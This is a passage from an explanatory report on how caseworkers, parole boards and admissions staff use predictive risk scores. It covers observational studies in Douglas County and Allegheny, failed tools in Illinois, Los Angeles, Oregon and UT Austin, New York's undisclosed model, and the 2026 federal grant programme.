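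Engler thinks few college staff have the technical background to question a vendor about its models, and warns that an aid officer might wrongly assume an algorithm has already accounted for a family's hardship. In RNL's survey, only 11% of private four-year colleges and 2% of public ones had a plan for governing their use of AI.

Many college leaders are also afraid to discuss merit aid because of competition law. Their fear dates from 2013, when the US Department of Justice investigated talks between college presidents about giving less merit aid to students who did not need it. The department dropped the inquiry. In October 2025, the Republican chairs of congressional committees and subcommittees that oversee competition law wrote to EAB because they suspected that colleges using the same software might be coordinating their prices without speaking to each other (Grassley, Jordan and colleagues,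 2025).

In the letter, Congress asks EAB what each product does, what it recommends, what data it uses and which colleges buy it. It needed to ask because EAB had not made all of this public, although the company has more than 350 clients and advertises up to 200 variables for setting one student's price.

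## Recordings of and interviews with people who use the scores

Researchers have recorded staff at work, watched them and asked them to explain their decisions, to learn what official records leave out. Those records can show that a screener closed a report with a high score, but not whether the screener distrusted the score, knew something the score didn't reflect or never looked at it.

### Team meetings in Douglas County

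Douglas County filmed 52 screening meetings for Eiermann and colleagues but properly saved only 41 of the recordings. The recordings come from the county's randomised trial, so only some of the 207 reports came with a score. The researchers grouped caseworkers' remarks by theme, repeated this independently and settled their disagreements. They could not track individual caseworkers across meetings, so a few talkative people may have made many of the remarks.

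Staff had received three hours of training, but many still knew little about the score. Some admitted they had not read the training materials, and others did not know which records the model used.

When a very high or very low score matched the team's view, caseworkers noted the agreement and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score they agreed with. So if the team already wanted to close a report, they would not have noticed that the score was low only because the family's records were incomplete.

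The teams found scores in the middle of the range frustrating. When one team could not decide whether a complicated report justified an investigation, they opened the score and found an 8, which seemed to match their own uncertainty. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as useless.

But an 8 is a low score rather than a neutral one, since fewer than 5% of children who score that low go into care within two years. The screen showed the placement rate for every score, yet caseworkers discussed only the number out of 20, and may have read an 8 as nearly halfway between safe and dangerous. A team could have decided to usually investigate above a certain placement rate, but the researchers saw no team do this. They suggest that caseworkers either overlooked the percentages or thought the rates in the middle of the scale were too similar to matter.

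### Explaining away a surprising score

Caseworkers often guessed the score before opening it. In one meeting the guesses were 8 and 15. After someone said that the family's history was not too bad, a caseworker decided to "stick with 8". When a score surprised caseworkers, they usually looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering the report.

The most common complaints were that the model gave too much weight to the past or to particular risk factors, and that it lacked context. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the family's earlier problems. In four other cases, teams closed reports because the family already had a social worker or the parents had been referred to a drug counsellor. Caseworkers also considered who had made the report, and trusted nurses and police officers more than parents in the middle of a divorce.

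Some of these objections were correct, because the model did leave out the new allegation. Others were based on mistakes. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model didn't use criminal records. In one case, the new report said that the parents had been sober for two weeks, and caseworkers thought the score was too high "probably because of the alcohol". The model could not have responded to drinking described only in that report. A team that misunderstood the score could still make the right decision, but it would not learn when to trust the score.

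A high score changed the final decision in only two cases. In one, the team had planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing the score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team changed its mind. In the other case, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one caseworker uncomfortable, so the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed investigating both reports together.

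Both changes led to more scrutiny of the family, which fits the trial's finding that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports. If only half of the 207 reports came with a score, the score changed about 2% of the decisions on those reports.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between the scores and the teams' decisions, which they take as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. The estimate is too imprecise to show much, since the odds of an investigation could plausibly be less than half as high or nearly twice as high when the score is ten points higher. Even a precise estimate would not show whether the scores influenced decisions, because decisions can match scores that nobody has seen, as they did when Pennsylvania's forecasts arrived late.

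None of the caseworkers objected on principle to using a score. The researchers suggest that the tool may have been too new to provoke resistance, or that caseworkers, who often leave the job quickly, have too little power to resist.

### What Allegheny's screeners knew

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes about 37 hours of watching and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny, where staff had used their tool for about five years. These appear to be the same 13 people whose views on race Cheng and colleagues reported. The researchers watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the score, and watched supervisors make 14 decisions.

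The county publishes technical documents about the model but deliberately told staff very little about how it works. The designers feared that staff who knew would change what they entered to get the score they wanted. One screener asked the interviewer which facts the model used, and another wondered whether it counted dead relatives.

Staff tried to work out how the tool calculated the score. Screeners placed informal bets on the score before running the tool. Some staff ran it with and without a particular relative to see how much that person affected the score. One person avoided entering too many types of allegation if these seemed likely to raise the score unfairly. Keeping the calculation secret was supposed to prevent this kind of behaviour.

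Staff were partly right about what affected the score. They correctly believed that repeated reports and younger children raised it. They also thought that it rose with the number of people named in the report. This is true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but the model gives a negative weight to the number of children. Many believed that receiving public benefits counted against a family, although the model no longer used benefit records. One screener said that the allegations made no difference to the score, then saw it go up after adding new ones.

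These beliefs affected decisions. When parents in a custody dispute kept reporting each other, screeners assumed that the number of reports had inflated the score and gave it less weight. They also corrected for errors and gaps in the model's data. In one case, staff overrode a high score that seemed to result from including a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, they investigated despite a low score because the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative.

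Some staff disputed the score's purpose as well as its accuracy. One screener pointed out that contact with the agency in itself makes removal more likely, because only the agency can remove a child. The same screener had heard that the tool would find families the agency might otherwise miss, but saw that families it already knew well were getting high scores. A county official said in 2018 that staff needed to learn to trust the score, but more trust would not address the objection that removal within two years is the wrong thing to predict.

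Others found the score useful when they were unsure or short of time. One screener gave it more weight in reports about a dirty house, where personal values might distort the screener's view. Like the teams in Douglas County, staff found mid-range scores hard to use, and they generally ignored them.

### Pressure to agree

Allegheny's staff knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often staff overrode the high-risk default. Nobody had told them how many overrides were too many, but in some months they felt they had made too many. Some said they occasionally agreed to an investigation against their own judgement. One explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

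Staff had to explain overrides in writing, which added to the pressure. The designers hoped the explanations would make staff think and would reveal errors in the model, but staff found writing them tedious and doubted that anyone used them. Some who got a reply said it mainly told them why the score was right, and they stopped giving feedback. They believed they now disagreed with the score less often than before.

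Investigators had to visit every family that staff screened in, so they pushed staff to screen in fewer. One supervisor said that investigators complained about unnecessary cases. The supervisor found it hard to explain that a high score had led to the visit, because investigators never saw the scores. Kawakami and colleagues watched this supervisor close a report with a score of 13, partly to spare investigators the work.

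This account comes from the staff who felt the pressure, and managers might describe the same meetings as ordinary quality control. Supervisors elsewhere viewed the score more favourably. *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023) draws on 26 interviews and seven observations in two counties where teams discussed the score. Supervisors in particular valued it as extra information and a form of accountability. Staff also reported technical faults, trouble understanding the score and cases in which it conflicted with what the law required.

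### Parole boards

Prison Policy Initiative (2025), a campaign group, says parole boards often refuse release even when risk tools recommend it. To study how commissioners use these tools, Shammas observed 20 hearings at a California men's prison for people serving life sentences for *The Perils of Parole Hearings* (2019). Ten of the state's 12 commissioners took part in at least one.

In one case, a psychologist had rated the man's risk of violence as moderate. A commissioner said that moderate was neither good nor bad but "in the middle". The panel gave the rating as a reason to refuse parole, though Douglas County's teams would probably have ignored such a rating. The panel also cited a moderate-to-high score on a scale for sexual offenders and a psychopathy score above the average for male prisoners. Its other reasons included home-made alcohol found nearly ten years earlier, a mobile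 phone found almost five years earlier and its view that he lacked "insight", meaning an adequate understanding of why he had committed his crime.

The word "insight" came up 141 times in the 20 transcripts. Shammas argues that commissioners mix formal scores with their own impressions when they judge insight. It is hard to tell from a hearing how much weight they give each, because the panel decided in private during a 15-minute break and observers heard only the reasons it chose to announce.

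*Philosophies and Decision Making in Parole Board Members* (Ruhland, 2020) draws on interviews with US board members. It cites a 2015 survey in which every board in a state with indeterminate sentences, which leave the release date open, reported using a risk tool. But boards differ in how much they rely on these tools. Serin reports in *Parole Decision-Making and Empirical Practice* that parole authorities surveyed in the United States and Canada claimed to consider all the available information equally, whether or not research links it to success on parole. When asked more detailed questions, they showed a good understanding of which facts deserve more weight. Their general description of how they decide may therefore not match what they do.

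For *To Parole or Not to Parole?*, Lackenby (2018) interviewed 33 parole board members in England and Wales, about a fifth of those then active. The members wanted to understand why the person had offended, what had changed in prison, and whether the supervision plan would work. A capable supervising officer could make them more willing to release someone with complex risks. Lackenby did not identify risk scores as a theme, but members may still have used them, for example by relying on reports whose writers had consulted a score.

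*Individualizing Risk* (2017) is based on fieldwork in California's parole system. Staff who supervised people after release gave little weight to statistical tools and preferred their own experience, feelings and moral judgement of the person.

### Admissions readers

There is much less evidence from colleges. Georgia Nugent, whose account is described earlier, spoke as a college leader, not as someone who sees a score while judging an application. In the trial by Lee and colleagues, researchers knew which score an officer could see and whether the applicant got in, but not what the officer thought of the score. Colleges where a committee discusses applicants could record those meetings, as Douglas County recorded its own. A reader working alone could explain each decision aloud, as Allegheny's screeners did for the researchers.

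### People who are scored

Prisoners can describe parts of risk assessment that staff may not notice. *Being assessed, being processed* (2025) draws on interviews with 26 men serving life sentences for murder in two English prisons, who had served 17 years on average. Their accounts cover the whole process, including psychologists' reports and hearings, not just statistical scores.

Many prisoners felt that the prison system had ignored them for years and then suddenly taken an interest in old incidents. One man thought he was ready to move to an open prison until an official told him that he should already have had a full psychological assessment, and admitted that the system had forgotten him. Another said that the board spent perhaps half an hour of his hearing on a codeine prescription, longer than it spent on his crime. The board had a reason to ask, because he had a history of opiate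 abuse.

The men did not generally reject the idea of assessing risk. One who had killed his wife accepted a requirement to disclose any new relationship. But many had expected the board to recognise that their character had changed, and found that it asked mainly about specific risks.

The prisoners also adapted their answers to the process. One estimated that 90% of the men in his prison told parole boards what they wanted to hear, while another described laying his "soul bare". A man who maintained that he was innocent of murder still accepted responsibility for managing the risks described in his file. An assessment that uses such answers partly measures how well a prisoner understands what the assessor wants.

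Kawakami and colleagues describe two earlier studies that sought families' views. In 2019, Brown and colleagues held workshops with communities affected by child-protection tools to ask what concerned them and what would make them more comfortable with the tools. In 2021, another group asked parents and social workers across the United States what they considered fair. The people in the second study may not have had any experience with such a tool, so their answers are more about what a fair system should do than about what it is like to be scored.

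A parent may also be unable to say what a score changed. In Allegheny, neither families nor investigators know the score, so a family can describe how the investigation felt but not whether the score caused it.

### Four patterns of use

Eiermann and colleagues distinguish four ways officials respond to scores: deferring to them, using them selectively, complying for show and resisting them.

Staff are more likely to defer to a score when they think it is more accurate than they are, learn something new from it or need to save time. Allegheny's staff suggest that another cause is that managers watch how often people override it. Some followed scores they did not trust, so frequent agreement with a tool does not prove that staff trust it.

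Staff in Douglas County mostly used the score selectively. They had time to talk, had information that the model lacked and seemed to face little routine pushback from supervisors, although one team worried that the score would lead a supervisor to overturn its decision to close a report. They also had an established process for deciding together before they opened the score. Allegheny's screeners used their score selectively too, but had more reason to defer to it when it was high.

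Compliance for show means following the required steps without letting the score affect the decision. Staff can do this most easily when their agency requires them to open a score but not to act on it. Douglas County's teams came close to this with mid-range scores, although they seemed to want help and were disappointed not to get it.

Eiermann and colleagues report that open resistance is more common in studies of police and criminal courts. Judges have more status and independence than caseworkers, and may see a score as a threat to their professional authority. One Allegheny screener hated the tool and thought it should have no role, but still had to run it.

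These explanations are tentative because the agencies differed in many ways at once. Comparing Douglas County with Allegheny cannot separate the effect of monitoring overrides from the effects of working in teams, having a default or using the tool for longer.

### What talk and outcome records can show

A recording can show that a team discussed a score and why they disagreed with it. Outcome records don't show the reason, so an override based on a father's absence looks the same as one based on a wrong belief about the model. An agency that wants fewer bad overrides needs to know the reason, because better training could correct the wrong belief but should not stop staff from using what they know about the father.

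People can also be wrong about what influenced them. One Allegheny screener said the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score, although the score was too low to trigger the mandatory default.

Recordings don't depend on people's memories, but they miss whatever people don't say. In the larger Colorado trial, having a score seemed to help staff choose which children to investigate, although the investigation rate was the same at every score. A transcript might not show this change, because a caseworker who reads the score and then pays closer attention to the new allegation may never say so. People may also behave differently on camera. One caseworker in Douglas County remarked that the researchers were watching them, though Eiermann and colleagues think deliberate self-censorship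 is unlikely because the conversation in the meetings was casual.

The transcripts contain a team's reasons for closing a report with a score of 19, but not whether the child was later harmed. Judging whether those reasons were good requires later records. A stronger study would link each reason to what happened to the child, and compare these outcomes with those of similar families whose teams had no score.

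The Douglas County recordings date from soon after the county introduced the tool, when staff had little experience of it, and the county has since updated the model. In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the score's estimated influence declined over time, whereas Allegheny's staff thought that they had become less willing to disagree with the score. New recordings in Douglas County could show whether the score now influences its teams more or less than it did.

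## Investigations, audits and abandoned systems

Journalists, auditors and officials often start with a child's death, internal documents or a list of old predictions to check. They report how particular tools failed, and sometimes what staff did with the scores.

### Illinois's 90% scores

Rapid Safety Feedback, the tool used in most of the counties Eiermann studied, came from Florida. Its purpose was to find the reported children most at risk of serious harm or death, according to the Chronicle of Social Change's *Illinois Drops Rapid Safety Feedback Predictive Analytics Tool*. Illinois adopted the $366,000 programme as part of reforms that followed a series of child deaths. The non-profit Eckerd Connects and its commercial partner, Mindshare Technology, searched the state's electronic files and gave children named in abuse allegations a score from 1 to 100, according to the Chicago Tribune's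 *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*.

The Tribune found that the tool gave about 4,100 children a 90% or higher probability of death or serious injury, including 369 at 100%. Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software* reports that the forecast covered two years. If the probabilities had been right, about 3,700 of the 4,100 would have died or been seriously injured in that time. The tool also failed to flag Itachi Boyle and Semaj Crosby, two children under two who died after several allegations of abuse.

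In December 2017 the director of the state's child-protection department, Beverly Walker, ended the programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much". The Associated Press (2017) reported that the department would instead change how it indexed and linked its investigations. The department was also considering changes to the law that would let it keep records of unproven allegations.

Eckerd Connects defended the model in its *Response to Chicago Tribune story*, saying that a score measured how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or severe maltreatment, not the chance that the child would come to harm. It said it had corrected confusing wording on the department's screens. Eckerd also blamed errors in the state's data, which it said the department had acknowledged. It recommended that experienced staff trained on the model, rather than front-line caseworkers, use the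 scores to decide which cases to re-examine.

This explanation makes the high scores less absurd, because many safe families can resemble the few in which a child died. But a caseworker who saw "90%" had no reason to think it measured resemblance. To turn the score into a probability, someone would have had to count how often children with that score were later harmed.

The unfavourable 2022 statewide evaluation described earlier is better evidence about the model's usefulness than the wrong label or the two missed deaths, because it did not start from a few tragic cases. The wrong label does not prove that the model ranked children badly, and neither do the missed deaths, since a tool that flagged four of every five children who later died would still miss one in five.

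### Los Angeles's false alarms

Los Angeles County tested its first tool, Project AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment), before any caseworker used it. The county worked on it with the software company SAS, and it scored the likelihood of a tragic outcome for children known to the county. SAS ran the model on past reports and checked what had happened to the families, according to WitnessLA.

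Nash (2017), in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics in Assessing Safety*, told the county's elected supervisors that AURA had correctly identified 171 high-risk cases and raised 3,829 false alarms. About 4% of its flags were right. Nash, a retired judge who led the county's Office of Child Protection, warned that so many false alarms could overwhelm the child protection system. He also objected that SAS kept the formula secret. The county dropped the project.

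AURA may still have ranked families well. Fostering Reform (2016), a blog that defended the tool, reported that the 20% of cases with the highest scores included 83% of the serious events. If one report in 100 leads to such an event, 1,000 reports would include ten. Flagging the 200 reports with the highest scores would catch about eight of them, so about 4% of the flags would be correct, similar to Nash's figures.

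Flagging only the top 1% of reports would have produced a more manageable list. About 30% of the families in those reports had a serious event within six months. On the same assumption about the base rate, however, the list would have missed about seven of the ten events. Even if SAS had published the formula, the county would still have had to choose between missed cases and false alarms.

Nash went too far in describing the children behind the false alarms as not at risk. Fostering Reform points out that some had a serious event after the six months, and a child can be in danger without coming to harm. But 3,829 extra names are still a burden for an agency deciding how many families it can visit, even if some of those children were in danger.

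### High ratings that led to no action

The supervisors had asked for Nash's report after the death of 11-year-old Yonatan A. in August 2016. The county already used Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of questionnaires that caseworkers fill in by hand. In four investigations, its risk questionnaire had rated the boy's family as highly likely to be reported again. Each time, investigators found the allegations unfounded or inconclusive.

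SDM's manual recommends opening a case for continuing services when the risk rating is high or very high, even if the investigator has not confirmed the allegation. Nash reports on children who later died, nearly died or suffered another critical incident. Among those rated high or very high risk, staff had opened a case for 304 of the 471 with a confirmed allegation (65%), but for only five of the 167 without one (3%).

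Caseworkers departed from the rating partly because of county policy. In a 2010 memo, the county told them never to open a case for a child without a confirmed allegation, and its policy did not include the manual's later advice. Some also distrusted the tool. Several told Nash's office that they used it because they "have to" and that staff often filled in the questionnaire to document a decision they had already made, which Eiermann and colleagues would call compliance for show.

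An internal county review, also described by Nash, found that the use of SDM had contributed to nine of 15 bad outcomes. Staff had mostly filled it in wrongly, finished it late or overridden the result. These figures cover only cases with bad outcomes, so they cannot show how often staff disregarded a high rating and the child stayed safe. They do show that another rule can prevent staff from acting on a high score.

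### The county's second model

Los Angeles introduced a different model in three offices in August 2021. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a lasso model with 292 inputs that predicts whether a child under investigation will enter foster care within 24 months. The model has an AUC of 0.83. It flags investigations that score in the top 10% and include at least one child aged ten or under.

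Several of the county's choices address criticisms of AURA. The county owns the model, which leaves out race, location and records from other public agencies, according to Los Angeles County DCFS's *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (2022). The flag goes to a supervisor after an investigation has begun and does not recommend a decision. The flag is supposed to prompt extra help, such as an earlier consultation with a manager or a referral to a community service. Supervisors also get a summary of the family's history for every open investigation, flagged or not.

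In test data, 57% of the flagged children entered foster care, compared with about 8% of the others. The new model's flags are right far more often than AURA's, but the comparison favors the new model because about 13% of all investigated children entered foster care, whereas the tragedies AURA was meant to predict are rare. Foster care is also only a proxy for harm, so predicting it well does not show that the model would find more of the children likely to be killed or badly injured.

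Most tools in this field direct attention to high scores, but the pilot also used low scores to look for families whom staff should not have investigated. Reviewers listened to hotline recordings and read the files of closed, low-risk investigations of Black children.

In a September 2024 press release, *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety with Use of*, Los Angeles County DCFS reported significant improvements in child safety at the three offices. Because there were only three offices, a new manager or a change in staffing could account for some of the improvement. The department's *Report Addendum No.1* (2026) describes another use of the model, a process called Enhanced Referral Review, which began in July 2025. In April 2026, the county widened the criteria for selecting cases.

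### Oregon's withdrawal

Oregon's hotline staff began using a screening score in 2018. According to Techdirt's *Oregon State Officials Dump AI Tool Used To Initiate Child Welfare Investigations*, the state took the idea from Allegheny County but used only child-protection records and added a "fairness correction" to reduce racial bias. The newsletter article *Child-Welfare Agency Drops AI* reports that the model had more than 180 inputs and that social workers still decided what to do about each report.

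Findings about a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, put pressure on Oregon. In April 2022 the Associated Press reported, based partly on data from Carnegie Mellon University, that the tool had initially flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" neglect investigations. Weeks later, Oregon's agency emailed its staff that the hotline would stop using its own risk score at the end of June. The email cited "extensive analysis" and the aim of reducing disparities in who gets investigated.

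A spokesman, Jake Sunderland, told reporters that the algorithm could not work with the state's new screening process and declined to give more detail, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2022). The Pulitzer Center reports that Sunderland also said officials had long been considering a change. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, had asked the agency about racial bias before and after the Associated Press story.

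None of this shows that Oregon's own tool was faulty. The agency may have found racial gaps in its data, or it may have wanted to avoid the criticism that Allegheny was receiving. The Pennsylvania findings about flags are also weak evidence of how Oregon's staff used their scores, because staff decisions can have a smaller racial gap than the scores, as they did in Allegheny. Oregon could learn more by checking whether the racial gap in its investigations narrowed after June 2022.

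### The audit and federal inquiry in Allegheny

Allegheny has kept its tool despite the criticism. In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group published an audit of the tool. They argued that choices the developers had treated as technical were policy decisions. They also objected to the tool's use of past contact with the county's justice and mental-health systems, because a family cannot erase that history.

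*The Number That Knocks* (2026), a newsletter investigation by Project Milk Carton, reports that the federal government has been examining since 2022 whether the tool discriminates against disabled people, and had published no findings by July 2026. The concern is plausible because the model's possible inputs included behavioural-health records, so a parent's treatment for a mental illness could raise the family's score. But an open inquiry does not show that this happens, or that any effect is unlawful.

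The county says it never uses the tool to automate decisions. That addresses the claim that software alone decides which families to investigate, but staff still face the default and pressure not to override it. A more direct test for bias would compare how often children come to harm in families with the same score, with and without a disabled parent. If the children of disabled parents came to harm less often, the model would be overstating their risk. Comparing removals would be less convincing, because bias against disabled parents could affect removal decisions too.

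### What New York City tells families and caseworkers

New York City's Administration for Children's Services uses a model to pick out families from among those already under investigation. Documents that The Markup obtained for *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) show that the model uses 279 variables and was trained on cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. The variables include the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, and a caretaker's physical and mental health.

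A specialist team reviews the families with the highest scores, which can lead to home visits, calls to teachers and relatives, or consultations with outside experts. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* describes two models that the agency built with academic consultants, one for repeat maltreatment and one for severe harm. It reports that the models use more than 260 data points and were trained on cases from 2009 to 2017, so the two accounts may describe different versions.

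The agency does not tell parents, their lawyers or even caseworkers that the algorithm has flagged a family, according to *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse*, from Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in these cases. Nila Natarajan, one of its directors, said that nothing in the evidence its lawyers receive from the agency suggests the use of a model. The agency also refused a freedom-of-information request for the algorithm, saying that releasing it could endanger someone's life or safety.

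Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing Summarizes The Last 30* reports that the agency defends the scores by saying it uses them only to choose which cases staff review first, not to make final decisions. Extra scrutiny is useful if it finds a child in danger. But a call to a child's teacher affects the family whatever the investigation concludes, and parents who don't know about the score can't point out when it depends on an old or mistaken record.

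Secrecy also makes errors in the score harder to catch. Allegheny's screeners knew there was a score, so they could discount it when it seemed wrong. A New York caseworker who does not know that a model prompted a review has no reason to look for such an error. The specialist team might catch it, but only if its members check the model's inputs as well as the family's case.

### A model of past admissions decisions

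In 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin adopted GRADE (GRaduate ADmissions Evaluator) to assess applicants to its PhD programme. The department wanted to save its admissions committee time as applications increased. According to Texas Standard's *UT Quietly Ends Use Of Algorithm To Evaluate Computer Science PhD Applicants*, the system learned patterns from the department's past admissions decisions and looked for them in new applications.

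Inside Higher Ed reports that the department stopped using GRADE in early 2020 and that few people outside the department had heard of it. The department announced that it had dropped the system in a reply to a critical thread on Twitter. GRADE's creators were giving a talk about it at the time, according to The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020). Critics said the department should never have used GRADE, because a model trained on past decisions can repeat the biases behind them.

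That objection applies even if GRADE accurately predicts committees' decisions. If past committees undervalued applicants from little-known universities, a model that did the same would score well when tested against those decisions. To find the problem, a department would have to check another measure, such as how well students did after they arrived, and it would have that information only for students who enrolled (the selective labels problem).

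GRADE posed a greater risk than the score in Lee and colleagues' trial if readers used it to decide which files to spend less time on. A strong applicant with a low score might then never get the careful reading that would show the score was wrong. We cannot tell from the public outcry how often this happened, or whether GRADE changed whom the committee admitted.

### How common such failures are

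A case report can prove that a failure happened, and often how, but it cannot show how common such failures are, because reporters and officials do not pick tools at random. They look hardest after a child dies, a document leaks or researchers publish a troubling result, and they may overlook a mediocre tool at an agency that has had no scandal.

The number of agencies using these tools is also uncertain. The ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) found that child-protection agencies in at least 26 states and the District of Columbia had considered predictive tools, and that agencies in at least 11 states were using them. Dividing the known failures by 11 would not give a failure rate, because Illinois and Los Angeles had dropped their first tools before that survey, some states contain several agencies with different tools, and perhaps nobody has checked the other tools.

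Whether an agency stops using a tool is also an unreliable sign of whether the tool failed. Oregon gave little explanation for stopping, while New York has continued to use its model despite criticism. To estimate how often tools fail, researchers would need a full list of the agencies that adopted them and would have to test each tool in the same way, such as by counting how many flagged and unflagged children later came to serious harm.

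### The 2026 federal programme

The US government is now paying more agencies to try these tools. In March 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that oversees state child-welfare programmes, published *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*. In this brief, ACF argues that automated models are more accurate and consistent than questionnaires staff fill in by hand, and that trials and other studies indicate a "potential" to improve safety and reduce disparities. The Colorado trial supports this cautious claim, but its evidence on both points was fragile.

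ACF announced a $6 million grant programme in May. Under its funding notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), ten state, territorial or tribal agencies could each receive between $400,000 and $600,000 over three years. They could use the money to screen hotline calls, flag high-risk investigations, or do other tasks such as matching children with foster homes and balancing caseloads.

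The conditions on human decision-making are fairly loose. Applicants had to explain how staff would combine the model with "professional judgment and oversight". They also had to describe how they would recalibrate the model and set risk thresholds, including opportunities for "clinical overrides". Both a purely advisory score and a default like Allegheny's would meet these conditions. A legislature could make a score binding later, as Louisiana's did for parole.

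OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions to Advance Use of Predictive* (2026), published on 13 August, names the recipients of ACF's awards as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Their projects were due to begin on 30 September. Alex Adams, who heads ACF, said they all focus on "decision support, not decision making", according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Oklahoma's child-welfare director likewise promised that data would never replace staff's experience and judgement, according to Tulsa Today's *OKDHS Secures $600K Federal Grant* (2026).

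Some of the recipients have tried this before. Project Milk Carton lists Indiana, Ohio and Oklahoma among the states that Rapid Safety Feedback or an adaptation of it had reached by 2022. Before designing a new tool, those states could check the old scores, if they still have them, against what later happened to the children.

The pilots may not produce strong evidence about whether the tools help. Each recipient must evaluate its project, but its evaluation plan counted for only 10 of the 120 points available to applicants, and an agency could track its activities and outcomes without a comparison group. As far as the law allows, the notice also forbids spending on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion, but it gives credit for experience with "equity considerations". It is unclear whether a recipient could use the grant to measure racial gaps in its own decisions.

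States can also get federal help to buy a predictive tool without winning a grant. Adams told StateScoop that the federal government will pay half of a state's qualifying costs, with no fixed limit on this funding.
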